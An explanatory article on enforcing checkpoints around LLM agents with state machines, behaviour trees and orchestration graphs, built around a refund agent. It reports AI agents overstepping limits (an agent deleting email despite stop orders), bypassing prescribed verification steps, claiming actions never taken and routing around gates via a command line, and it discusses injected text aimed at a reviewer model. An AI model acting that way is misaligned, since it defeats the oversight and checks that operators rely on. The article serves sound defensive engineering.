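# Behaviour trees and state machines as enforced checkpoints around LLM agents

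## LLM agents, state machines and behaviour trees

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue text plausibly. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. The model receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Developers call the available actions "tools" and a request to use one a "tool call". The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and determines what happens next.

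Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often want a check to come first. They can write the requirement into the prompt and rely on the model to comply, or they can write the harness so that the program cannot reach the action until a check has passed. For the second approach, they have borrowed two control structures that predate language models, the state machine and the behaviour tree. Most current frameworks, however, offer the orchestration graph, which resembles a state machine but is less strict.

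Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, makes a related distinction between workflows, where predefined code sets the sequence of steps, and agents, where the model decides how to proceed. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents where flexibility matters more. In practice the distinction isn't strict, because a workflow may include an agent as one of its steps.

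### The plain agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which ends the turn. The basic cycle has no step that checks the final message against the work done.

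An agent that handles refunds for an online shop is a realistic example, since Anthropic lists issuing refunds among the actions open to customer-support agents. The agent reads a complaint and drafts a refund, the draft is checked against the order and the shop's policy, and the agent then either pays or passes the case to a person. In the plain loop, the developer gives the model tools for looking up orders, checking drafts, paying and handing over a case, and adds a line to the prompt telling it to always check before paying. The harness runs whichever tool the model requests, so if the model requests payment before the check, the refund is paid unchecked.

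### Why the model can skip an instruction

Developers have complained for some time about the limits of prompting. In *Agents Need Control Flow, Not More Prompts*, Suh (2026) argues that a developer who has started writing MANDATORY or DO NOT SKIP into prompts has got as far as prompting will go. Suh compares prompting to using a programming language whose statements are only suggestions and whose functions report success while hallucinating. Suh proposes moving the logic out of prose and into running code, with explicit state transitions and validation checkpoints. The post is an opinion and offers no data.

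*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a prompt cannot guarantee that a check runs before a write. A language model draws each output from a probability distribution, including the outputs that determine what happens next, so it will probably follow a rule in its prompt but may not. With an `if` statement, the programming language guarantees that the branch runs only when the condition holds. The paper adds that long prompts make the problem worse. When a prompt contains twenty or more rules, they compete for the model's attention, and the model stops following some of them after a few steps.

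They also argue that small error rates compound. If each control decision is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then *n* decisions in a row are all right with probability *pⁿ*. For 100 decisions that is about 37% at *p* = 0.99 and about 90% at *p* = 0.999. Errors in real runs are not independent, however, and an agent that reads its own results can often notice a slip and repair it, although for a payment the repair may come too late. The argument establishes only that better prompts and better models raise *p* without making it 1.

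An agent can also lose an instruction when its conversation history is shortened. The prompt grows with every tool call, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin explains that when a conversation nears this limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told. The agent began deleting mail and continued despite several messages ordering it to stop. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction. This explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director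 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction that turned up in the agent's files, but was not sure of having found them all. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also makes a weaker claim about the outcome, describing only an attempt to delete emails.

Keeping an instruction in the prompt does not ensure that a model follows it, either. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four models prompts containing written business procedures that used the word MUST and named the exact tool for each step. On one set of tasks, verifying business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed verification tools. Schabert and Peters describe these runs as calling none of the tools, although their general measure counts a run as a bypass if it calls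 fewer than half of those expected. A test that scores only the final answer would have recorded these runs as successes.

Stricter wording did not ensure that the model followed the procedure. When Schabert and Peters rewrote loosely worded procedures in this stricter form for one model, DeepSeek V3.2, its success rate across twelve domains rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They think a precise procedure gives the model enough information to infer the answer without following the steps.

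Qi and colleagues limit their argument to tasks with a known structure, and processing refunds is one such task. They grant that open-ended research or brainstorming may go better when the model controls the process.

### State machines

A finite state machine is a control program with a finite set of states and a list of transitions between them. The machine is in one state at a time and can change state only through a listed transition. An event, such as finishing a draft, can trigger a transition. A transition may also have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the transition can happen.

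State machines come from the theory of computation and the design of switching circuits. The two classical versions are named after George Mealy and Edward Moore, who published them in the mid-1950s. A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, while a Mealy machine's output also depends on the input. Statecharts, which came later, allow a state to contain a smaller machine. In their textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) say that state machines have long been the standard choice for switching between tasks in robots and game characters, because they are familiar and easy to implement.

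As a state machine, the refund agent looks like this:

| State | Work in this state | Guard on the way out | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The model reads the complaint and the order and proposes a refund | The draft is complete | Check |
| Check | A checker compares the draft with the order and the policy | The draft passes | Pay |
| Check | (same) | The draft fails | Person |
| Pay | Code calls the payment service | The service confirms | Closed |
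| Pay | (same) | The service reports an error | Person |
| Person | An employee decides the case | The employee records a decision | Closed |

Only one row in the table leads into Pay, and it starts from Check. The model can write anything in the Draft state, including a claim that the check has already passed, and the machine will still go to Check next. A structural checkpoint is an evaluation step that the control flow forces to run before a later step can start, and a gate is the code at that checkpoint that allows or refuses an action. The table gives no protection if the model can pay some other way, for example if the developer leaves the payment tool available during Draft.

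Colledanchise and Ögren point out that nothing in the formalism makes the guards on a state's exits mutually exclusive. Suppose the shop decides that a person must approve any refund above $200, and the developer adds a transition from Check to Person for those cases. A $300 draft that passes the check now satisfies both the new guard and the older one, so the developer has to rewrite the older one as "the draft passes and the amount is at most $200".

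That small revision illustrates their main complaint about state machines. A transition is a one-way jump, like the Goto statement of early programming languages, which Edsger Dijkstra criticised for encouraging tangled programs. Each state has to specify where to go next, so a developer who adds or removes a state must revisit every transition to or from it. A machine that must be able to switch from any of its *n* states to any other needs *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, or 90 for ten states. The refund agent has only five states and a handful of transitions, so the problem barely affects it.

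### Behaviour trees

Game developers devised behaviour trees to make the control programs of non-player characters more modular, so that they could build, test and reuse one behaviour without rewiring the others. Roboticists adopted them for much the same reason. Colledanchise and Ögren report that behaviour trees have been used for robotic manipulation at Carnegie Mellon University, in Scania's self-driving truck project, and in the Swedish university KTH's entries to the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in which robots fetch goods from a shelf. A behaviour tree works like a series of function calls rather than one-way jumps. A parent starts a child, which then returns control and a result to the parent.

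The root of the tree sends out signals called ticks at a regular rate. The inner nodes pass them down, and a node runs only if a tick reaches it. It then returns one of three statuses to its parent: success, failure or running, which means it has not finished yet. The leaves do the work, and are either action nodes or condition nodes. An action node does something, such as calling a payment service. A condition node only checks whether something is true, and returns success if it is and failure if it is not. It never returns running. Ordinary code or a language model may do the check.

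Inner nodes decide which leaf runs next, and two kinds do most of the deciding. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right for as long as they succeed. It returns failure as soon as one child fails, and success only when all have succeeded. A fallback node does the reverse, trying its children in order until one succeeds and returning failure only when every child has failed. If a child returns running, either kind stops there and passes that status up. (The textbook scheme also has parallel nodes, which tick all their children at once, and decorators, which modify a single child, for instance by capping the number of attempts.)

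Drawn as a tree, with children indented under their parent, the refund agent becomes:

- Fallback: settle the case
  - Sequence: refund the customer
    - Fallback: obtain a draft
      - Condition: does a draft exist?
      - Action: write a draft (the model)
    - Condition: does the draft pass the check?
    - Action: pay
  - Action: pass the case to a person

The first tick runs down the left side to the condition that tests whether a draft exists. There is no draft yet, so the condition fails and the fallback ticks the model, which writes one. The sequence then runs the check on the draft. If the draft fails, the sequence returns failure without reaching the payment, and the outer fallback tries its second child, which sends the case to a person. If the draft passes, the tick moves on to the payment.

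Neither a tick nor a three-valued status can carry a draft or an amount. Kelley (2024), in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, explains the usual solution, a blackboard, which is a shared store of named values that every node in the tree can read and write. The drafting node writes the proposed refund there, and the check and the payment read it. However, any faulty node can overwrite the draft after the check has approved it.

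Behaviour trees also re-check earlier conditions while a later action is running, because every tick starts again from the root. This suits robots better than refunds. A robot carrying a ball to a bin goes back to pick the ball up if someone knocks it out of its grip. In the refund tree, the check runs again on every tick while the payment is pending. That is useful if the order record changes in the meantime and the payment can still be cancelled, but it is a nuisance if a language model does the checking, because each call costs money and may give a different answer. Nodes with memory avoid the repetition by storing a child's success until the whole sequence or fallback has finished.

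In principle, behaviour trees and state machines can implement the same agent behaviours. They differ in how easily people can read, extend and reuse them, and theorists have since formalised that difference.

### Orchestration graphs

Most developers of LLM agents meet these ideas in a third form, the orchestration graph, which is a developer-defined graph of model calls, tools and routing rules. The LangGraph framework builds one from three parts, according to LangChain's *Graph API* documentation. The state is a shared record that every step can read and update, much like a blackboard. Nodes are functions that do the work, with or without a language model. Edges determine which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the state and returns the name of the next node. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated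 Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, find the same underlying graph in LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework, Haystack and visual editors such as Flowise, despite their different interfaces.

The refund agent translates almost line for line from the state machine. Draft, check, pay and person become nodes. A normal edge runs from draft to check. After the check, a routing function reads the verdict from the state and returns "pay" or "person".

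The resemblance can mislead in two respects. A textbook state machine occupies one state at a time, whereas a LangGraph node with several outgoing edges starts all of their destinations in parallel. LangChain therefore warns against giving one node both a normal edge and a routing function, because both paths can run. A normal edge left over from check to pay would send the money whatever the verdict. The other difference is that a routing function may itself call a language model. The model then chooses among the listed destinations, and the graph limits its options without making the choice predictable. A developer who wants a gate has to write that particular edge as plain code, or at least give the verdict to something other than the model that wrote the draft. (LangGraph also uses the word "checkpoint", but for a saved snapshot of the state from which an interrupted run can resume.)

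### Separating the checker from the actor

All three structures can force a check to run before the payment, but none ensures that the check is good. Suh concedes this in the post, calling deterministic orchestration only half the battle. Suh writes that without programmatic verification, the developer must watch every step, audit every finished run or take the output on trust.

In 2023, when AutoGPT was the best-known LLM agent, Seth Herd proposed a check he called internal independent review. Herd writes on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Before an agent acts on a plan, the harness uses a scripted prompt to have a fresh instance of a language model criticise it. Depending on the prompt, the instance might estimate how likely the plan is to achieve its goals or describe its worst possible side effect. Further instances estimate how probable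 each bad outcome is, and ordinary code averages their ratings. If the outcomes look too severe or too likely, the agent revises the plan or asks a human.

The review is independent in a limited sense. The new instance took no part in the reasoning that produced the plan, so anything that misled that reasoning can influence the new instance only through the plan's wording. In the refund agent, the checker would see the draft, the order and the policy, but not the conversation in which a customer persuaded the drafting model to be generous. Herd also expected the review to require little extra from developers, since they would already want to test whether a plan works and could ask the same reviewer about safety.

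Herd had several doubts about internal review. The reviewer can be no better than the model behind it, and the models of 2023 had what he called dramatic blind spots. Elaborate prompting and different kinds of model might cover some of these. The plan under review can also contain an attack, such as a sentence praising its own safety or an instruction addressed to the reviewer. A customer could plant such a sentence in a complaint and hope that the drafting model copies it. Even if the review works, the agent may interpret its goals differently from the people who set them. Herd concluded that internal review was not reliable enough to let an agent run unattended, and wanted additional outside review by humans with AI assistance. He also expected developers to come under pressure to weaken any review that used too many resources or vetoed too many plans.

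## How a check is built into control flow and what that guarantees

The refund agent's check appears in a diagram as one condition node in a tree or one routing function in a graph. The developer has to write a good deal of software to make it work, and a checkpoint that looks sound in the diagram can fail in that software.

### Building the refund check

To add the check to a tree that already has draft and pay actions, the developer puts the condition node between them in their sequence. In a graph, the developer replaces the edge from draft to pay with a check node and its routing function.

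What a check guarantees also depends on the nodes around it. Suppose too many refunds end up with an employee, so the developer wraps the condition in a fallback node whose second child asks a model whether the refund looks reasonable. A fallback succeeds as soon as one child does, so a draft now has to pass only one of the two conditions. If the developer puts both conditions directly under the sequence instead, a draft has to pass both.

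Code can check whether the order exists, whether the refund exceeds what the customer paid minus earlier refunds, and whether the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. It can't easily tell whether a photograph shows the kind of damage the policy covers, so a model or an employee has to judge that. The code conditions belong first in the sequence because they take very little compute and return the same result every time.

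A model acting as judge still has to produce success or failure. Dendron, Kelley's library for building language-model agents as behaviour trees, has a condition node for this. The node gives the model a question with a fixed list of answers and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. A function supplied by the developer then maps the most likely answer to success or failure. This avoids having to interpret free text, but the answers on the list need careful wording. If a model would naturally write "deny" and the list offers only "approve" and "reject", the probability assigned to "deny" doesn't count towards "reject", so the node can select "approve" even though the model favours denial. Kelley also noticed that open models of the time often revealed secrets they were supposed to keep, but were quite good at recognising attempts to extract them. This is some reason to expect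 a model to be better at judging a request than at responding to it.

Plain code should act on the check's verdict. The routing function returns "pay" if the verdict is exactly "pass", and "person" for anything else, including an empty answer, a malformed one or a timeout. If the developer instead shows the verdict to a model and lets it choose the next node, the model can ignore the verdict. The drawback of the strict version is that every refund goes to an employee whenever the checker is down.

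The program also needs evidence that a step has happened before it moves on. A model can write that it has refunded the customer when no money has moved. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) put an LLM agent inside a state machine that ignores such statements. A step counts as done only when a valid execution has left a receipt. In their version for real tools, the receipt is a tool call whose output includes the current request's work-order number. Each request has a new number, so an old receipt can't be used as evidence of new work. Of the earlier kinds of system they compare, only workflow engines such as Temporal and Airflow require such evidence. For the refund agent, the move to Closed should depend on the payment service's confirmation of that refund. A cautious developer adds a postcondition, which is a condition node after the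 payment that looks up the refund in the shop's ledger.

When a step returns "failure", the outer fallback passes the case to a person. This is acceptable for a rejected draft or a declined payment, but not for a payment request that times out, because the money may already have gone. If the action returns "failure" and an employee then pays by hand, the customer may get two refunds. The payment action should instead keep returning "running" and check the ledger on later ticks until it shows whether the payment went through.

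### Binding the approval to the draft

Another problem arises in a plain sequence of draft, check and pay when the payment action returns "running". Every tick restarts the sequence at its first child, which prompts the model for a draft, so the model writes a second draft while the payment is pending. The check then runs on the second draft, and the amount on the blackboard no longer matches the amount the payment action sent.

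The consequences are worse when the check takes time. Suppose an employee has to approve the refund, and the approval action returns "running" for an hour while the employee looks at a draft for $60. A later tick regenerates the draft, this time for $80. Every node runs in the prescribed order, but when the employee clicks "approve", the approval action returns success and the next node pays the $80 on the blackboard.

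A tree that checks whether a draft exists before it calls the model, as the refund tree does, avoids this accident, though another node can still overwrite the draft. Nodes with memory avoid it too, but they can skip a check that ought to run again. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *BehaVerify*. They recreated another group's drone controller and used a tool that proves or refutes statements about behaviour trees to test whether the drone always lands when its battery becomes critical. The tool found a run in which it doesn't, because a sequence node with memory resumed the child it was already running and the tick never reached the battery checks. Libraries also define sequences differently. The sequence in PyTrees corresponds to the reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, so the same diagram can behave differently in the two.

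The more reliable remedy is to tie each approval to the exact content that the check saw. In a graph, the three functions might look like this:

```python
def check(state):
    draft = copy_of(state["draft"])
    order = orders.load(draft.order_id)
    if judge(draft, order, POLICY) == "pass":
        approvals.add(fingerprint(draft, order.version))
        return {"verdict": "pass"}
    return {"verdict": "fail"}

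def route(state):
    return "pay" if state["verdict"] == "pass" else "person"

def pay(state):
    draft = copy_of(state["draft"])
    order = orders.load(draft.order_id)
    if not approvals.use_up(fingerprint(draft, order.version)):
        raise PaymentRefused
    payments.send(draft)
```

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole draft, so changing $60 to $80 produces a different one. The list of approvals is stored where the model can't reach it. Each approval works only once, which prevents a second payment on the same permission. The order's version number changes whenever anyone edits or refunds the order, and the approval then lapses. A change between loading the order and sending the money could still go undetected, but developers can lock the order record to prevent this. The pay function rejects an unapproved draft even if the graph sends one there by mistake.

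### The guarantee and its four conditions

Payment cannot start without a passed check if every path from the start to "pay" goes through "check" and leaves it on a pass. To test a design, a developer can delete the transition from "check" to "pay" and search for any remaining route to "pay". The refund agent has no such route. If the graph has loops, the search must begin at every step that can change the draft. Otherwise, a path that passes the check, revises the draft and then pays would count as safe.

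Nothing in this argument depends on what the model writes, so the guarantee survives a change of model. It does rest on four conditions:

- No other path leads to the action.
- Code decides the transitions.
- The check relies on facts that the model cannot write.
- The verdict is correct.

Other paths to the same action are easy to overlook. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a paper about programs that monitor other programs, gives the example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The ban holds only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including ways deep inside the system. Similarly, an agent with a command line and a copy of the payment key can pay without using the payment tool, and so can a second agent with its own access. Agents do find such routes, according to a study that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,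 2026) reviews. The developer's best protection is to keep the key where only the pay function can read it.

The condition about transitions clearly fails when a model picks the next node. It also fails, though less obviously, when code picks the node by searching a model's reply for the word "approved", because a reply explaining why the refund should not be approved also contains that word.

If the check compares the refund with an order total read from the blackboard, where the drafting model put it, the model has supplied both numbers. The check above avoids this by loading the order from the database. Schneider likewise requires that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's own records. For the refund agent, those records include the approvals, and the policy text needs the same protection.

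A developer can establish all of this by inspecting code and permissions, but that does not establish whether the check's verdict is correct. If a model judges, somebody has to measure how often it is wrong, and even a check in plain code may apply a rule that misstates the shop's policy. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent's model also builds the state machine from the user's instructions and works out which step each request refers to, so the model's mistakes in either task cause mistakes at the gate.

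### What a gate cannot make happen

Even with all four conditions in place, a gate that only stops things can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved this for mechanisms that watch a program's steps as it runs and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

Let σ be a run of the program, finite or infinite, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A set of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every unacceptable run σ, there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i] is acceptable. In other words, every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. A monitor can enforce only safety properties because it has access only to the steps so far, not to future steps or other possible runs. To reject a run at all, it must do so after a finite number of steps.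 And because the program might stop at any moment, the monitor can't allow a run that is currently unacceptable on the chance that a later step will repair it.

"No payment without an earlier pass on the same draft" meets the definition, because once a payment breaks this rule, nothing later can undo the violation. "Every valid claim eventually gets paid" does not, because the payment could still come as long as the run is unfinished. In Schneider's example, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can obey it by shutting down and never serving the customer.

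Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. If every valid claim must be paid within five days, the violation is final on the sixth day, and halting the program doesn't stop the deadline from passing. Other rules fall outside the theorem because they can't be checked from a single run. For example, the shop might want the tone of a complaint not to affect the amount refunded. Checking this requires comparing the run with what would have happened had the customer written differently, and a monitor has access only to the current run.

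The theorem also implies that a developer can run several monitors together and enforce all of their rules, and that a gate stricter than its rule requires still enforces that rule. But this means that even a gate that refuses every refund satisfies the shop's safety requirement.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker exclude that solution by requiring enforcement to be sound, so that the output always obeys the rule, and transparent, so that a run which already obeys the rule keeps the same effect. They then study monitors that can not only halt a program but also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action it never attempted. These monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

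A harness that runs the control flow has some of this extra power. When a draft passes the check, the sequence node ticks the payment code itself, without needing a request from the model. The harness can therefore ensure that an approved draft leads to a payment attempt. But it can't insert a good draft, because no code can write one, and it can't make the payment service respond.

The gate in Zhang and colleagues' system is closer to Schneider's. It refuses a forbidden step and reports the refusal to the agent on the next turn. This prevents the agent from repeating a finished step, carrying out a cancelled one or, if the state machine's prerequisites are correct, starting a step too early. The agent can still fail to do a step that is due, or refuse to redo one when the user has authorised it. It can do a permitted step that nobody asked for, unless the gate also checks each action against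 the current request.

### Swapping and verifying parts of a tree

Developers often praise behaviour trees for letting them replace one subtree without re-examining the rest. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) state this property as a theorem in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*. They translate a tree into a graph whose nodes are actions and whose arrows are labelled with return values such as success and failure. Execution starts at one node and follows the arrow that matches each node's return value until it reaches a node with no matching arrow, then selects that node's action.

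A module in such a graph is a group of nodes that can be entered from outside only through a single entry node. When execution leaves the group, the next node depends only on the return value, not on which member returned it. Similarly, a function's caller receives the return value but not the line that produced it. In the graph of a behaviour tree, the modules correspond to the subtrees. The theorem also covers generalised trees whose nodes can return more values, so a developer could give a timed-out payment its own status.

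Biggar and colleagues proved that replacing a module is no harder to verify than replacing a single action. If a new action guarantees at least as much as the old one and returns the same values in the same situations, everything already verified about the whole tree remains true. The same test applies to whole subtrees, so a developer only has to examine the part that changed.

Biggar and colleagues exclude memory, parallel nodes and decorators from their proof. They also assume that an action's return value depends only on the state of the world, and that choosing an action takes negligible time. A language model may not satisfy either assumption. It may accept a draft on one call and reject the identical draft on the next, and a call can last long enough for the order to change before it finishes, so "the same values in the same situations" has no clear meaning.

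If the developer's proof assumes nothing about the content of a draft and covers both success and failure of the drafting node, it holds for any drafting model, so the shop can change that model without redoing the proof. If the shop changes the model in the checking node, the payment will still wait for a pass, but the new model will accept different drafts, so the shop has to measure again how reliable a pass is.

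A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite system can reach, and either confirms a statement about the system or returns a run that violates it. A tool by Serbinowska and colleagues translates a behaviour tree into input for nuXmv, an existing model checker. The translation treats a whole tick as one step, which greatly reduces the computation needed. On a test tree with 2,055 nodes, one kind of statement took about 2 seconds to verify and another about 154. When they instead encoded each node visit as a separate step, the checker exceeded a five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

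The tool lets a developer declare that a leaf may produce any value from a list, and the checker then explores every value. For example, a drone might move north, south, east or west arbitrarily. It can still reach its goal from any point along the way, but it is not guaranteed to get there eventually, because it might move back and forth between north and south for ever.

A developer can represent the language model as a leaf that may write a valid or an invalid draft and return any status. A proof that payment happens only if the current draft has passed the check then holds whatever the model does. A proof that every case eventually closes will fail, because the leaf may produce bad drafts forever. Limiting the number of drafts in code fixes this, provided that the employee who receives the case eventually decides it.

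Serbinowska and colleagues also verified trees with a neural network in a leaf, by tabulating the network's output for every possible input. The number of possible inputs limits this method, not the size of the network. They trained two networks to steer a drone across a ten-by-ten grid with 22 obstacles. Each network took the drone's position and the goal's position as input, which gave 10,000 combinations to tabulate. The checker proved that neither network ever steers the drone into an obstacle. For the network that had matched all of its training data, it also proved that the drone always reaches an accessible goal. The other network had matched 99.95% of its training data, and the checker found a run in which the drone stopped and never reached the goal.

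Such a table is impossible for a language model, because ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁴⁰ inputs. The proof therefore has to include the model as a leaf that might do anything, so it can't show that the model does its job well.

A proof also covers only the requirements someone has stated. The research group behind the original drone controller had a tool that could express the battery requirement but had not used it to check that requirement. Biggar and colleagues also show how fixing one fault can introduce another. Their own solar-powered drone had to land before its battery ran out and eventually take a photograph. The first design checked the weather before the battery, and a checker found that the drone could lose power while avoiding wind. When they reversed the order, the checker found that the drone could land with a low battery and never take off again. The second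 design would have passed if they had required only that the drone land in time.

Some ordering requirements are simpler and need less machinery to check. In *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues worked with the German company Magazino, whose warehouse robots run on large trees. One node may compute a position that a distant node needs, but the tree's structure doesn't show the dependency. For each dependency, their tool uses an automated planner to search for a run that reaches the second node before the data exists. It first discards irrelevant parts of the tree, so it can handle trees of more than 3,000 nodes. To apply this to refunds, a developer would declare that the check produces an approval and the payment requires one. Declaring that every new draft makes the old approval unavailable, an extension they mention,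 would let the planner search for the re-tick problem too.

### Proven controllers around a neural one

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, proved that a system with an unreliable neural network inside its behaviour tree can avoid bad actions and still reach its goal. Their tree gives priority to an emergency controller, which takes over when the system gets close to a forbidden region. If there is no emergency but a time limit has expired, a conventional controller runs. The network has control the rest of the time.

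The proof requires an emergency controller that provably keeps the system out of the forbidden region and returns it to a safe distance. The conventional controller must provably reach the goal in finite time without triggering the emergency controller, since the two could otherwise undo each other's actions forever. Neither the conventional controller nor the network may move the system further in one time step than the width of the safety margin. Under these conditions, the system stays out of the forbidden region and reaches the goal within a bounded time, whatever the network does.

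Sprague and Ögren tested the design in a simulation where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. They measured effort as the total force applied over time. The network alone used 3.73 units, close to the optimum of 3.70, but had no guarantee. The conventional controller used 8.40. The combined tree, which had the guarantee, used 4.48, about 20% more than the network alone.

The order of priorities transfers well to LLM agents. An employee can fill the conventional controller's role and receive the case after a set time or number of drafts. The proof of safety does not transfer, because it depends on the margin. A cart approaches the edge in small steps, which leaves time to intervene, but a single payment can cause the whole loss at once. The refund check therefore has to evaluate each payment before it happens.

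A shop can recover part of the margin by limiting the size of each refund. Suppose code caps every automatic refund at $20 and sends all further cases to an employee once the day's total reaches $480. As long as refunds go out one at a time, automatic refunds then can't exceed $500 a day, however badly the model and the checker perform.

### What the error rates add up to

Some invented numbers show how much a forced check is worth. Let *p* be the share of proposed refunds that are bad, *s* the share for which the agent skips the check, and *b* the false-acceptance rate, the share of bad refunds that the check passes when it does run. A bad refund goes out if the agent skips the check, or if the check runs and passes it. The share of all proposals that end as bad payments is therefore

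*p*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

With *p* = 5%, *s* = 10% and *b* = 20%, this comes to 1.4%. Forcing the check sets *s* to zero, which reduces the result to *pb*, or 1.0%. If the agent then sends 10% of bad refunds around the gate, for example through a command line with the payment key, the figure returns to 1.4%.

| Arrangement | Bad refunds paid per 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|
| No check | 500 |
| The prompt asks for a check, and the agent skips it 10% of the time | 140 |
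| The program forces the check | 100 |
| The program forces the check, but 10% of bad refunds take another route | 140 |
| The program forces the check and allows three attempts at each bad refund | 244 |

On these numbers, a better checker would help about as much as forcing the check. If the agent still skipped 10% of checks but *b* fell from 20% to 10%, 95 bad refunds would go out. Doing both would cut that to 50. The gain from forcing alone is *ps*(1 − *b*), so it shrinks as models skip fewer checks. At a skip rate of 1%, forcing would prevent only 4 bad refunds in 10,000.

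The calculation assumes that the agent skips checks on bad refunds as often as on good ones. That may be optimistic, since a long and confused conversation could produce both a bad draft and a skipped check. If the agent skipped 40% of checks on bad refunds, 2.6% of proposals would end as bad payments, even with an overall skip rate of 10%, and forcing the check would prevent far more of them. The calculation also assumes that *p* and *b* stay the same once the check is compulsory, but they might change if, for example, the refunds that used to go unchecked are also the hardest to judge.

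Retries can more than cancel the benefit of forcing the check. Suppose the model keeps producing a bad draft for the same case and the harness allows three attempts in all. If the check's errors are independent across attempts, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the forced check lets through more bad refunds than the single check that the agent sometimes skipped. A checker that makes the same mistake every time would pass only 20% of bad cases, however often the agent tried. If the drafting model sees the reasons for each rejection, it could raise the pass rate above 49% by rewording the draft around them.

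False rejections also accumulate. If a long task contains ten checks and each wrongly rejects 2% of good actions, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of runs with only good actions are interrupted at least once. This again assumes independent errors, and the share would be lower if the false rejections were concentrated in the same runs. Repeating each failed check once would cut the share of good runs interrupted to 0.4%, but would also raise each check's false-acceptance rate from 20% to 36%.

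## Experiments that show, tell or enforce the state of a task

Comparing finished products can't show how much a gate adds, because two agents usually differ in model, prompt and tools as well as in control flow. In an experiment published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues kept the model, the task rules and the test conversations the same. They varied only how the state of the task reached the agent. (The developers of FlowAgent had earlier switched its advising and blocking controls off in turn, but they relied on a language model to grade compliance.)

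### The procurement test

The agent in the test is a project assistant that buys equipment for a client. Its prompt contains a plan of five to eighteen steps, such as sending out a request for quotes, and some steps require others to be done first. A script sends 44 user messages, which request steps out of order, cancel one halfway through and change some of the prerequisites. The agent should carry out each permitted step once, when asked. It should decline blocked and cancelled steps, and repeat a finished step only when the user explicitly orders a redo.

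The state machine gives every step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled. As in the version with real tools, it marks a step done only when it gets a receipt. Here the receipt is a line of text containing the current work-order number and the step's completion code, which appears only in the plan. A program scores each conversation by looking for exact matches to these lines, so no model grades the answers. A conversation succeeds only if the agent gives receipts for all the steps it should and no others.

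The harness also makes a separate call to the agent's model to identify which step a message is about and whether the user has ordered a redo. This call, the matcher, agreed with the script at least 99.7% of the time on the script's standard wording.

The experiment compares four arrangements:

- The agent has only the plan and the transcript of the conversation.
- The harness adds a checklist to every user message, with the correct status of each step.
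- The harness adds a directive instead, a single line that applies the state to the current request, for example by telling the agent that the step is done and not to repeat it.
- The harness adds the same directive, and a gate refuses to record any booking that the state forbids.

The checklist comes from the test's own records, so it is always right. The directives and the gate use a state machine that the agent's model built from the plan, and this state machine may contain mistakes.

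One conversation in the paper shows how the arrangements differ. The agent obtains an insurance certificate for a delivery on turn 15. On turn 20 the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance, giving a new work-order number but no instruction to redo anything. This is a trap, and the right response is to confirm that the certificate exists. With only the transcript, the agent booked the work again. With the checklist, it noted that the step was marked done but still booked it again. With the directive, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. It did the same in the fourth arrangement, so the gate had no repeat booking to block. The refund agent would face the same trap if a customer asked about a refund it had already paid.

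### How much each arrangement helped

The main runs used two open models, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters) and the newer, smaller Qwen3.6-35B (35 billion). "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before each reply. Each figure is the share of 128 conversations with ten-step plans that the agent completed without a mistake.

| Arrangement | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B with thinking |
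|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 25% | 80% |
| Checklist | 55% | 32% | 80% |
| Directive | 84% | 68% | 88% |
| Directive and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

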